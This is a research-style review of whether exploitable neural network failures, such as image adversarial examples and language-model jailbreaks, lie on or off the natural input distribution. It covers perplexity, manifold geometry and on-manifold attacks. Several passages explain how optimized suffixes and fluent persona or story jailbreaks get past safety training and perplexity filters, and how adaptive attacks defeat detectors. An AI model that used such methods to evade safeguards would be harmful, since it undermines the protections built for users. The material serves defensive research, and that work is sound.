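# Whether exploitable neural network failures lie on or off the natural input distribution

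## Natural and unnatural inputs, and why the difference matters for defence

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. A language model is a network that takes text cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, and writes its answer one token at a time by drawing from those probabilities. Both kinds of network make mistakes, some of which people can exploit. Researchers disagree about whether the exploitable mistakes occur on inputs that arise in ordinary use or on inputs that only someone trying to break the network would produce.

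Image classifiers can fail on both unnatural and natural inputs. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a finding by Szegedy and colleagues that a small, computed change to the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph can make a classifier return a different label, although the two versions typically look identical to a person. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents thousands of unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. They include pictures of a swimming alligator that classifiers took for a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame. The researchers estimate that people label about 90% of the collection correctly.

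Language models show the same contrast. A model with safety training normally refuses to explain how to make a dangerous chemical. It may answer if an attacker appends about twenty unreadable tokens chosen by an optimization program. It may also answer a well-written request that sets the question inside a story or assigns the model a persona.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a network err. Gilmer and colleagues define the term by the attacker's intent and stress that the input need not be special in any other way. An adversarial example may therefore contain computed noise or be an unaltered photograph. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The usual measure of either is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the intended failure. Because the rate counts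 only inputs that an attacker picked, a rate of 80% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users run into the same failure.

### Four meanings of "natural"

People who call an input natural may mean any of four properties, and an input can have some of them without the others.

One way to define a natural input is geometric. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static, so real images occupy a very small part of the space. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a synthetic data set that shows why. Their program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. The letter, the typeface and those few settings determine all 784 pixel values, so the possible images form a thin, low-dimensional set inside the 784-dimensional space.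 Researchers call such a set the data manifold. An on-manifold input lies on it, while an off-manifold input lies some distance away, in a direction in which real data do not vary.

Even a faint change can push an image off the manifold. In EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, certain background pixels have the same value in every image. Stutz and colleagues point out that an image with one of those pixels altered has zero probability under the data distribution, even if nobody could see the change. For photographs the manifold is unknown, so researchers have to approximate it, often with a second network trained to generate images. A judgement that a photograph lies off the manifold is therefore only as reliable as the approximation.

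Natural can also mean probable under a model of images or text. Probability is a matter of degree, whereas an input is either on the manifold or off it. A photograph of an alligator from an odd angle, half hidden by weeds, lies on the manifold of real photographs because a camera took it, but it may still be very rare. For text, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, ask whether a jailbreak "is likely to occur in the distribution of text". They estimate that distribution by counting how often each pair of adjacent tokens appears in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts and code. A different model would rank some texts differently. A model that counts adjacent pairs, for instance, assigns a high probability to a nonsensical sentence if every pair in it is common.

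Plausibility to a person is a third property. Gilmer and colleagues define a "non-suspicious input" as anything an attacker might submit that a human would take for a real input. This standard is looser than invisibility because there is no original to compare with. A disguised face, for example, only has to look like some real face. Plausibility also matters only where a person sees or hears the input. In one of their scenarios, a television advertisement contains a hidden command for a voice assistant, and it has to sound innocent only if a listener is in the room. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service whose attackers would need changes that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that people do not check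 the inputs to language models, so an attacker has even less reason to hide anything.

Finally, an input may be natural because it appears in a system's real traffic. This depends on what users send, so one can only learn it from logs. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, examined WildChat, a public set of 3.2 million conversations with ChatGPT models recorded between April 2023 and July 2025. In 18.4% of them, the model's replies contained a marked block of code. The figure probably overstates the share among users at large, because the chatbot ran on a site popular with programmers. It also excludes code or error messages that users pasted in.

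Text that users routinely send can still be improbable under a language model, and pasted material is the clearest example. A user might copy forty lines of an error log into a chat window and ask what went wrong. The request is routine, but the log consists of memory addresses, file paths, version numbers and timestamps, and most of those tokens are hard for a model of general text to predict. Zhong and colleagues found that low-level programming made up 8.3% of the coding conversations whose topics they analysed, with prompts full of assembly-language terms such as "mov", an instruction, and "eax", the name of a processor register. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as examples of naturally improbable content that a filter for improbable text may flag falsely.

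A prompt can also be fluent but unlikely to come from a user. A request for a sonnet in which a lighthouse keeper explains compound interest to a walrus is grammatical and easy to read, and few of its words would be improbable to a language model, but very likely nobody has ever sent it. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction with a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region holds all possible text. The next holds meaningful text, and the one inside that holds text like a model's pre-training data, which the researchers use as a stand-in for what users will ask. The innermost holds the prompts used in safety training, though the researchers note that it may not fit wholly inside the pre-training region. Garbled suffixes belong only to the outermost region. Jailbreaks written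 in good prose fall within the region of meaningful text, but the researchers still consider them far from natural text because someone designed them to break a model.

That last placement is debatable, because a jailbreak that works gets posted online, other people copy it, and it becomes part of the traffic. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources. Whether these prompts count as natural depends on whether "traffic" includes people attacking the system, so a claim about the natural distribution has to state its setting. Addepalli and colleagues also report that models such as GPT-4 sometimes answered a question they had refused when it was merely paraphrased, with no trick added. That finding does not depend on whether attackers are counted in the traffic.

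### Perplexity

The standard measure of how improbable a text is goes by the name of perplexity. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, and a language model that gives each token a probability in the light of the tokens before it,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A text's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprise per token.

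Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.006. Their surprises are 0.69, 2.30, 3.91 and 5.12 nats. The average is 3.0 nats, so the perplexity is e³, or about 20. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1,000 corresponds to an average of 6.9 nats per token.

Dividing by n makes long texts comparable with short ones. Without the division, every long text would look impossible, because even an ordinary passage of 100 tokens, at 3 nats each, has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. An exact wording of that length is unlikely to recur, so a claim that such a text "occurs naturally" has to be about texts of its kind.

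Averaging over the whole prompt, however, can hide a short garbled stretch. If a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each and 20 garbled ones at 9 nats each, the average is 3.6 nats, for a perplexity of about 37, and the garbled part barely shows. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried computing perplexity over short windows of the prompt, so that a single garbled stretch could stand out.

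Perplexity also has no meaning apart from the model that assigns the probabilities. Boreiko and colleagues chose a table of token pairs over a neural language model partly because scores from different language models are not comparable. Their cut-off for natural text is a perplexity of 38,276 over eight tokens, which would be far too lenient for a modern language model but is reasonable for a model that uses only the previous token.

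### How often a network fails, and whether someone can find the failure

Let the failure set F be the set of all inputs on which a network fails. For a classifier, F contains the inputs it labels wrongly. A language model samples its answers, so it can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with it on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) handles this with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer to a given prompt shows a given behaviour. We can then put a prompt in F if its elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half.

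If D is a natural distribution, for example the queries that a particular chatbot receives in a day, the average-case question concerns the size of

$$P_{x \sim D}(x \in F)$$

which is the probability that an input drawn from D lands in the failure set. It is what a test on randomly sampled inputs estimates.

A small value does not mean few failures. Jones and colleagues point out that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, whereas evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. If one query in a million produces a failure, a service with a billion queries a day has 1,000 failures a day. A developer who tests 1,000 queries beforehand has about one chance in a thousand of seeing even one. In general, if the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each of them once, the probability of at least one failure is

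$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. With every pᵢ at one in a million, it is about 0.1% for a thousand queries and 63% for a million.

An attacker does not draw inputs from D, so the average failure rate can be quite misleading about the risk from attack. Suppose model A fails with a probability of one in a million on every query, while model B always fails on one query in a million and never fails on the rest. On queries drawn at random from D, both models average 1,000 failures per billion queries and have the same aggregate risk. An attacker needs about a million attempts on average to make model A fail, whatever the wording, but an attacker who knows one of model B's bad queries can make it fail every time. Jones and colleagues capture this difference with the worst-query risk, which is the largest elicitation probability among n sampled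 queries.

An attacker can submit inputs that would never appear in a sample from D, even a sample of a billion queries. P(x ∈ F) can therefore be zero while F contains inputs that reliably break the network. Worst-case safety depends on whether an attacker can find and submit any member of F with a feasible amount of computation. The suffix search that Jain and colleagues studied used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimated that such attacks require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. But the attacker only has to run the search once. Jain and colleagues note that suffixes found on openly available models often work on commercial ones too, so the person who uses a suffix need not be the person who searched for it. Boreiko and colleagues write that safety training ensures safety in the average case but does not currently extend to attackers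 who are actively trying to get around it.

Researchers studying image classifiers mostly report an error rate that averages over images but takes the worst case over changes to each image. They draw photographs from the natural distribution, let an attacker make the most damaging change to each within a size limit ε, and count how often the classifier then errs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this rate is an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst-case guarantee. It estimates the fraction of natural images that lie within ε of the failure set F. That fraction can be close to 100% even when F itself has almost no probability, so a classifier can score excellently on ordinary photographs and still have a failure within ε of nearly every one.

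### What a defender can do in each case

A distribution filter is a defence that rejects improbable or unusual inputs, regardless of what the user is asking for. Such a filter could be enough if every input an attacker can find that causes a failure is unnatural in some measurable way, and ordinary users seldom submit anything unnatural in that way. Nobody would have to repair the network or even understand why it fails, because the bad inputs would never reach it.

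Both parts of that supposition must hold, and the part about ordinary users is easy to underrate. Boreiko and colleagues chose a cut-off, which they call very conservative, that accepts 99.9% of ordinary prompts in an outside collection of instructions. If a service's traffic resembled that collection, the cut-off would reject a million harmless prompts in every billion. At a failure rate of one in a million, the filter would reject a thousand harmless prompts for each failure it could prevent. Jain and colleagues used a stricter filter that flagged about one ordinary prompt in ten. They judged that dropping those prompts would be untenable for a service, though they saw some use in sending them on to further checks.

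The half about attackers depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues argue that any fixed procedure for producing adversarial examples defines a distribution, and a defender with samples from it can train a detector. The argument fails once the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defender's model, since there is then no fixed distribution to learn. So a filter's success against all of last year's attacks is evidence only about those attacks. For it to be evidence that exploitable failures are unnatural as such, the filter would have to hold up against adaptive attacks, whose designers know about the filter and look for members of F that pass it.

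If exploitable failures also lie among natural inputs, no setting of the filter helps with those. A cut-off strict enough to reject a fluent jailbreak would also reject ordinary requests that read like it. Pratap and colleagues ran a perplexity filter on jailbreaks of this kind, and it detected none in 3,000 records, even though the people who wrote the prompts had not tried to evade that filter.

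The remaining defences are to train the model itself to refuse, or to add a content classifier, which rejects inputs or outputs for their subject matter, however natural they are. Subject matter is a better criterion than naturalness, since a request for a dangerous recipe has the same subject in polished prose as in garbled text. But the classifier is usually a neural network too and has its own failure set. Boreiko and colleagues remark that a judge that could detect every jailbreak would solve the whole problem, but that no such judge is currently feasible.

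A content classifier cannot catch most image classifier errors, because the images, such as a photo of a swimming alligator, show nothing forbidden. The repair has to come from a better image classifier or from a surrounding system that tolerates mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues argue that self-driving cars need that tolerance. Some stop signs have blown over and some intersections lack a sign they should have, so the car has to stay safe when its detector finds no sign, whether or not anyone has tampered with the pixels.

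## Imperceptible pixel noise and the directions in which real images do not vary

Since 2013, researchers have proposed several explanations for why accurate image classifiers fail on inputs so close to nearly every photograph. In most of them, the errors lie away from real images, where a filter might catch them. But one explanation, supported by a surprising experiment, is that the errors come from patterns that real images contain.

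### Rare pockets and added-up changes

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability one, yet there are rational numbers as close to it as you like. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a contrived rule for telling positive numbers from negative ones, which is right about every irrational number and wrong about every rational one. The rule will almost certainly make no errors on numbers drawn at random, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. The counterpart for images would be pockets of misclassified images, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that every photograph is close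 to one. Szegedy and colleagues offered this only as a possibility, and Tanay and Griffin point out that it doesn't explain why a trained network would follow such a rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes of that size. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker adds a change η to the image x, the score becomes

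$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no single value may change by more than ε. The attacker shifts the score furthest by raising every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every value that has a negative weight by ε. The shift is then

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where n is the number of input values and m the average absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.01, the shift is about 5.9. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of that size can take a class from 5% to 95%. The signs matter enormously. If the attacker chose them by coin toss and every weight had the same absolute value, the typical shift would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. This fits the observation that random noise of the same strength seldom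 changes a label.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the ordinary score wᵀx also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio between the shift and the score stays the same. A shift of 5.9 matters a great deal if scores normally lie between −3 and 3, but very little if they run into the hundreds. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. Although the number of inputs rose more than fiftyfold, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were just as visible as before. They also constructed two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the noise no weight, so changing its answer requires lightening or darkening the right half, which a person would also see as a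 change of class.

Networks are also less linear than the argument assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a method for finding exactly where a network switches from one linear formula to another along a straight path through image space. Paths in an adversarial direction crossed more of these switches than paths in random directions, and the paper concludes that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. That may be too strong, since a count of switches does not measure how much the slope changes at each one. The arithmetic still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up, but it doesn't explain why a network's weights should be sensitive to patterns so unlike anything a person would look for.

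### What training leaves unconstrained

The off-manifold account begins with training, which compares a network's outputs with the correct labels only at the training images. These images all lie on or near the data manifold. Suppose real photographs vary in 100 independent directions out of 150,528. The labels help fix the decision boundary, the surface where the network scores two classes equally, along those 100 directions. There are no examples in the other 150,428 directions, so the boundary can go anywhere there as long as it separates the classes where it crosses the manifold. It can even run almost parallel to the manifold at a very small distance. Every photograph is then on the correct side of the boundary, but a short step in a direction in which photographs do not vary crosses to the wrong side.

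Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let each data point have coordinates x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other and x₂ is always 0. A classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + kx₂ labels every point correctly whatever the value of k. The distance from each point to the boundary is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}$$

No test on real data could distinguish the classifier with k = 0 from the one with k = 99. With k = 0, the distance to the boundary is 1, and the shortest path across it runs straight towards the other class. With k = 99, the distance is about 0.01, and the shortest path runs almost entirely along x₂, which is unrelated to the class.

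Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They proved that adversarial examples for linear classifiers can become arbitrarily strong, with no loss of accuracy, as the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data vary little. They measured the tilt as an angle from a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average image is nearest. Overfitting can cause the tilt, because a direction with little variation may happen to separate a few difficult training images, and the classifier then needs a large weight to exploit it. In their experiments, a strong penalty on large weights nearly removed the problem, and a weak one made it severe. The account also fits the fact that random noise is harmless in high dimensions, where a random step is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that affects the classifier's output.

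Their proof covers only linear classifiers. For deep networks, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) reports a related observation about adversarial training, which means training a network on perturbed images with their correct labels. Attacks on these networks produced images closer to an estimated data manifold, and closer still when the training used stronger attacks. The paper conjectures that adversarial training undoes the tilt.

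### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, went further and described how training would bring the boundary so close. In their model, the manifold is like a horizontal sheet with photographs of cats and guacamole scattered over it. An untrained network's boundary passes above or below the sheet. Early in training, corrections at the misclassified photographs pull the boundary towards the sheet until it lies nearly flat against it, which they call clinging. After that, training only has to push shallow dimples into the boundary so that it passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The network then classifies every image above the boundary as a cat, including a vast number that look nothing like one.

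If the dimpled manifold model is right, a perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as guacamole need not look green or mushy, because it moves the image off the manifold of natural images, while guacamole photographs lie along it. On this account, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples in the decision boundary.

In their simplest experiments, they trained a small network on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a flat sheet inside a cube. In both, the boundary approached the data within a few passes through the training set and then formed dimples. They then trained a much larger network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. The average distance from the test images to the boundary fell quickly at first and then fluctuated without falling further. That agrees with the two phases, although the distance was already small before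 training began.

In the most direct test, Shamir and colleagues measured the direction of the perturbations relative to the image manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, and split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the approximate manifold and a part perpendicular to it. For each data set, they divided the length of the whole perturbation by the length of the part along the manifold, so a higher ratio means a more nearly perpendicular perturbation. Random directions also give high ratios, because most directions in image space point away from a thin manifold.

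| Data set | Input values | Manifold dimensions in the approximation | Ratio for random directions | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Share of score change from the part along the manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 16 | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

The perturbations were far from parallel to the manifold in all three cases, but they were more perpendicular than random directions only on CIFAR-10. These results therefore give little support to the part of the model in which training creates especially steep slopes away from the manifold. They support quite well the weaker claim that the networks were roughly as sensitive to directions in which photographs do not vary as to any others. A network that responded only to the ways in which photographs vary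 would have a ratio of 1, and the ratios for these networks were far from 1.

The last column adds less information than it seems to, because its values can be roughly predicted from the ratios. If a network is almost linear over such short distances and the perturbation follows its steepest slope, the part of the perturbation along the manifold should contribute to the total effect in proportion to its squared length. For these ratios, the predicted shares are about 7%, 3% and 3%, close to what Shamir and colleagues measured.

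They also found that the part along the manifold often made visual sense. On one handwritten 8, it blackened segments of the loops to make a 2, and on a picture of a plane, it turned the grass blue, like the sea around a ship. When they restricted the attack to the approximate manifold, it needed changes about four to six times as large. However, the approximation is rough. For CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's reconstructions differed from the originals by roughly 25 times the length of a successful perturbation, so the experiment relies on the manifold having about the same orientation at the photograph as at its reconstruction.

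### How much of image space a network assigns to one class

Tilting and dimples concern the boundary near real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked instead at the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call its perceptual manifold. For a class c, and for images whose D values lie between 0 and 1, it is

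$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class and p₀ is usually 0.9. To sample from this set, they started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to raise p(c | x), until the network was 90% confident that it was seeing, say, a cat.

They then asked how many directions the samples spread over. The variation in a set of samples can be broken down into D perpendicular directions with variances λ₁ to λ_D. The participation ratio is

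$$d_{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots + \lambda_D^2}$$

If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18, or 2, because one direction has most of the variance. The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not dimension in the strict sense. The strict dimension is D for every network, because p(c | x) changes smoothly with the pixels, so a small enough change in any direction keeps an image inside the perceptual manifold. Salvatore and colleagues also estimated the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, but this method gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

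They first examined a conventional CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 94.78% of clean test images correctly but none reliably under attack. Its perceptual manifolds had participation ratios of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real images of a single class, the ratio was about 10 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 20. On ImageNet, a standard network's ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. They found similar values in CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. A caption of meaningless letters gave the same result as a sensible one. Their threshold for CLIP excluded typical photographs, which score about half as high, so CLIP's perceptual manifolds consisted largely of images unlike real photographs.

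To connect these numbers with adversarial examples, they calculated how far a random point in the image cube lies from a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}^2\right] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2$$

Here R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the squared distance in directions the ellipsoid does not extend into. With D = 3,072, this term is about 509 for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The second term is the remaining gap if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point in its own directions. In their simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The squared distance between two random points is 512.

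This is a toy model, since a network's perceptual manifold is not an ellipsoid. The distances it gives are also too large for an imperceptible attack. Changing each CIFAR-10 value by up to 8/255, the usual limit, moves an image a squared distance of at most about 3. The calculation supports the general idea that a set spread over more directions is nearer to everything else, but it doesn't show that such a set comes as close to natural images as real adversarial examples do.

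The test on actual networks used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy (the share of images they still label correctly under attack). More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their perceptual manifolds lay further from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues saw the same trends on ImageNet. Distances measured from real photographs of other classes were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely followed them. For a few classes in the most robust networks, with participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140, the sampled images looked like horses, dogs or deer, but for almost all other classes and networks they looked like noise.

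These results are all correlational. Developers often make networks robust through adversarial training, which could separately reduce the spread of the perceptual manifolds and increase robustness. The link between spread and distance is also partly built into the method. Uniform noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network becomes confident after the search has barely altered the noise, the samples are still nearly uniform, so the measured ratio stays near its maximum. A ratio of 3,060 still shows that almost any random image is a short distance from one that the network confidently labels a cat, but it isn't independent evidence that high dimension causes the short distance.

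Studies of vision-language models, which handle both images and text, have looked for a similar departure inside the network. These models represent each image by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embeddings of clean images vary mainly in relatively few directions. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, found that in CLIP, the embeddings of perturbed photographs had more weight in directions in which clean embeddings hardly vary. Reconstructions from the ten main directions of clean variation were also less accurate for perturbed embeddings than for clean ones. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, report that attacks on three such models tended to shift internal representations towards directions that the next layer suppresses.

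These results concern a manifold of embeddings rather than of pixels, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used attacks designed to disturb the embeddings. Their proof that perturbed embeddings must leave the manifold assumes that clean and perturbed embeddings both follow Gaussian distributions. The difference between clean and perturbed embeddings was much smaller for attacks aimed at a later stage, where some models merge image and text, and for attacks designed to evade their detector.

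### Noise that teaches a network about clean images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that at least some adversarial noise is meaningful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on the natural distribution, here the one that the data set's images come from:

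$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some positive correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label of a natural image, but a small adversarial change can make it misleading. For example, each of the 3,072 values in a small picture might be on average 0.01 higher than some midpoint for cats and 0.01 lower for dogs, with independent random variation of 0.25 around that average. A guess based on one value would be right about 52% of the time, but a guess based on the average of all 3,072 would be right about 99% of the time. An attacker could make a cat's average look like a dog's by lowering every value by 8/255, or about 0.03, which a person would hardly notice. Ordinary training rewards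 only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a pattern of this kind.

To test whether such patterns exist in real data, they chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, at random in one version of the experiment. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the picture to the new class, then relabelled the picture to match. A picture that was plainly a dog might now carry the label "cat", and nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone, and it achieved good accuracy on clean, correctly labelled ones.

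With random relabelling, a picture's visible content does not predict its new label, so the fresh network can only have learned the labels from the perturbations. What it learned also worked on unperturbed photographs of cats. This suggests that the perturbation for "cat" contains a pattern found in real cat photographs. It would explain why perturbations computed for one network often fool another, because networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the result, concludes that these patterns cannot be quirks of one training set. It also describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw, so the patterns may be partly visible to people.

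In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they started with an unrelated one and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's internal response to it matched its response to the original. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on clean images and considerable resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to guide the adjustments instead, the classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. The weakness therefore seems to come partly from the data.

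Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment geometrically, without assuming that the noise contains predictive patterns. In the earlier example, photographs of cats and guacamole lie on a horizontal sheet at height 0, and everything above the boundary counts as cat. The first network's boundary passes at −1 beneath the cats and +1 above the guacamole. The attack pushes cat photographs down to −2, where they are labelled "guacamole", and guacamole photographs up to +2, where they are labelled "cat". A second network trained on these displaced pictures has to place its boundary above the displaced cats and below the displaced guacamole. If it again leaves a gap of about 1, its boundary lies at −1 where the cats were and at +1 where the guacamole was, almost exactly like the first network's. A clean cat photograph at height 0 is above this boundary, so the second network classifies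 it correctly.

The explanation depends on that gap. A second network that placed its boundary more than 2 units from the displaced pictures would misclassify the clean ones. Shamir and colleagues support the explanation with a schematic drawing and no separate experiment. They do not explain why perturbations transfer between networks, whereas Ilyas and colleagues can. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the off-manifold directions may correspond to the non-robust features, and they do not claim that the two accounts conflict. Salvatore and colleagues object that if networks were vulnerable only because they used certain features, robust networks would simply ignore those features, and there would be no reason for their whole perceptual manifolds to shrink.

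The accounts are easier to reconcile if photographs do vary slightly in the directions that an attacker uses. A direction with very little variation can still help to predict the class, and Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt along such directions. The faint cat pattern would then be natural in a photograph of a cat. Adding it to a photograph of a dog would produce a combination that rarely or never occurs in real photographs, even though each part does. To catch it, a filter would have to detect the mismatch between the faint pattern and the visible animal.

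Predictive but non-robust features cannot explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that do not exploit such features, and a network trained on those examples does not learn to classify clean images.

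## Errors found while staying on the image manifold

If adversarial noise works by pushing photographs off the data manifold, a filter that recognised off-manifold images would stop it. An attacker would then have to look for errors among the images that remain. Several groups have looked for such errors and all have found them, but they disagree about how common the errors are and whether they differ from a classifier's ordinary mistakes.

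### How a search stays on the manifold

An ordinary attack looks for the most damaging change δ to the pixels of an image x:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and L is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The limit ε keeps every pixel close to its original value, but the altered image can still leave the manifold.

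To stay on it, the attacker needs a decoder, a program that turns a list of numbers z (the latent code) into an image. For the synthetic letters of Stutz and colleagues, the decoder is the drawing program itself, and the latent code contains the shift, shear, scale and rotation. The attack changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y)$$

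An attack that stays on the image manifold might turn a letter A by another five degrees and slant it slightly, but it can't lighten a single pixel in the corner, because no setting of the decoder that draws the image does that. If the decoder is smooth, the attacker can calculate how each setting affects the loss and adjust them accordingly, just as an ordinary attack does with pixels.

A change to the latent code can also alter what the image really shows. Closing the lower curve of a handwritten 5 makes it a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" is right. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an altered image x̃ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and

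$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other label } y'$$

where p is the true distribution of images and labels. In other words, the original label must still be the most likely one. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs. Researchers get around this by using a separate decoder for each class, by rendering the same three-dimensional object throughout, or by choosing images whose correct label a program can compute.

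### Searches on a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues also used the synthetic letters to check whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold. For each perturbed image, they searched for the closest image that the program could draw of the same letter in the same typeface. It was almost always the unperturbed original, so the perturbation had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. The angle is not very informative, since random changes are also nearly perpendicular to a thin manifold, but the measurement confirms, without relying on an approximation of the manifold, that the perturbed images were off it.

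When Stutz and colleagues let the attack change only the drawing program's settings, they still found errors, although these were significantly harder to find. They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, classifiers made fewer errors on fresh test images and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, meaning mistakes on new data of the same kind as the training data. The attack finds these mistakes faster than random testing would. Training on these adversarial examples also improved accuracy on fresh letters, especially when there were few training images, as expected if they were useful extra examples.

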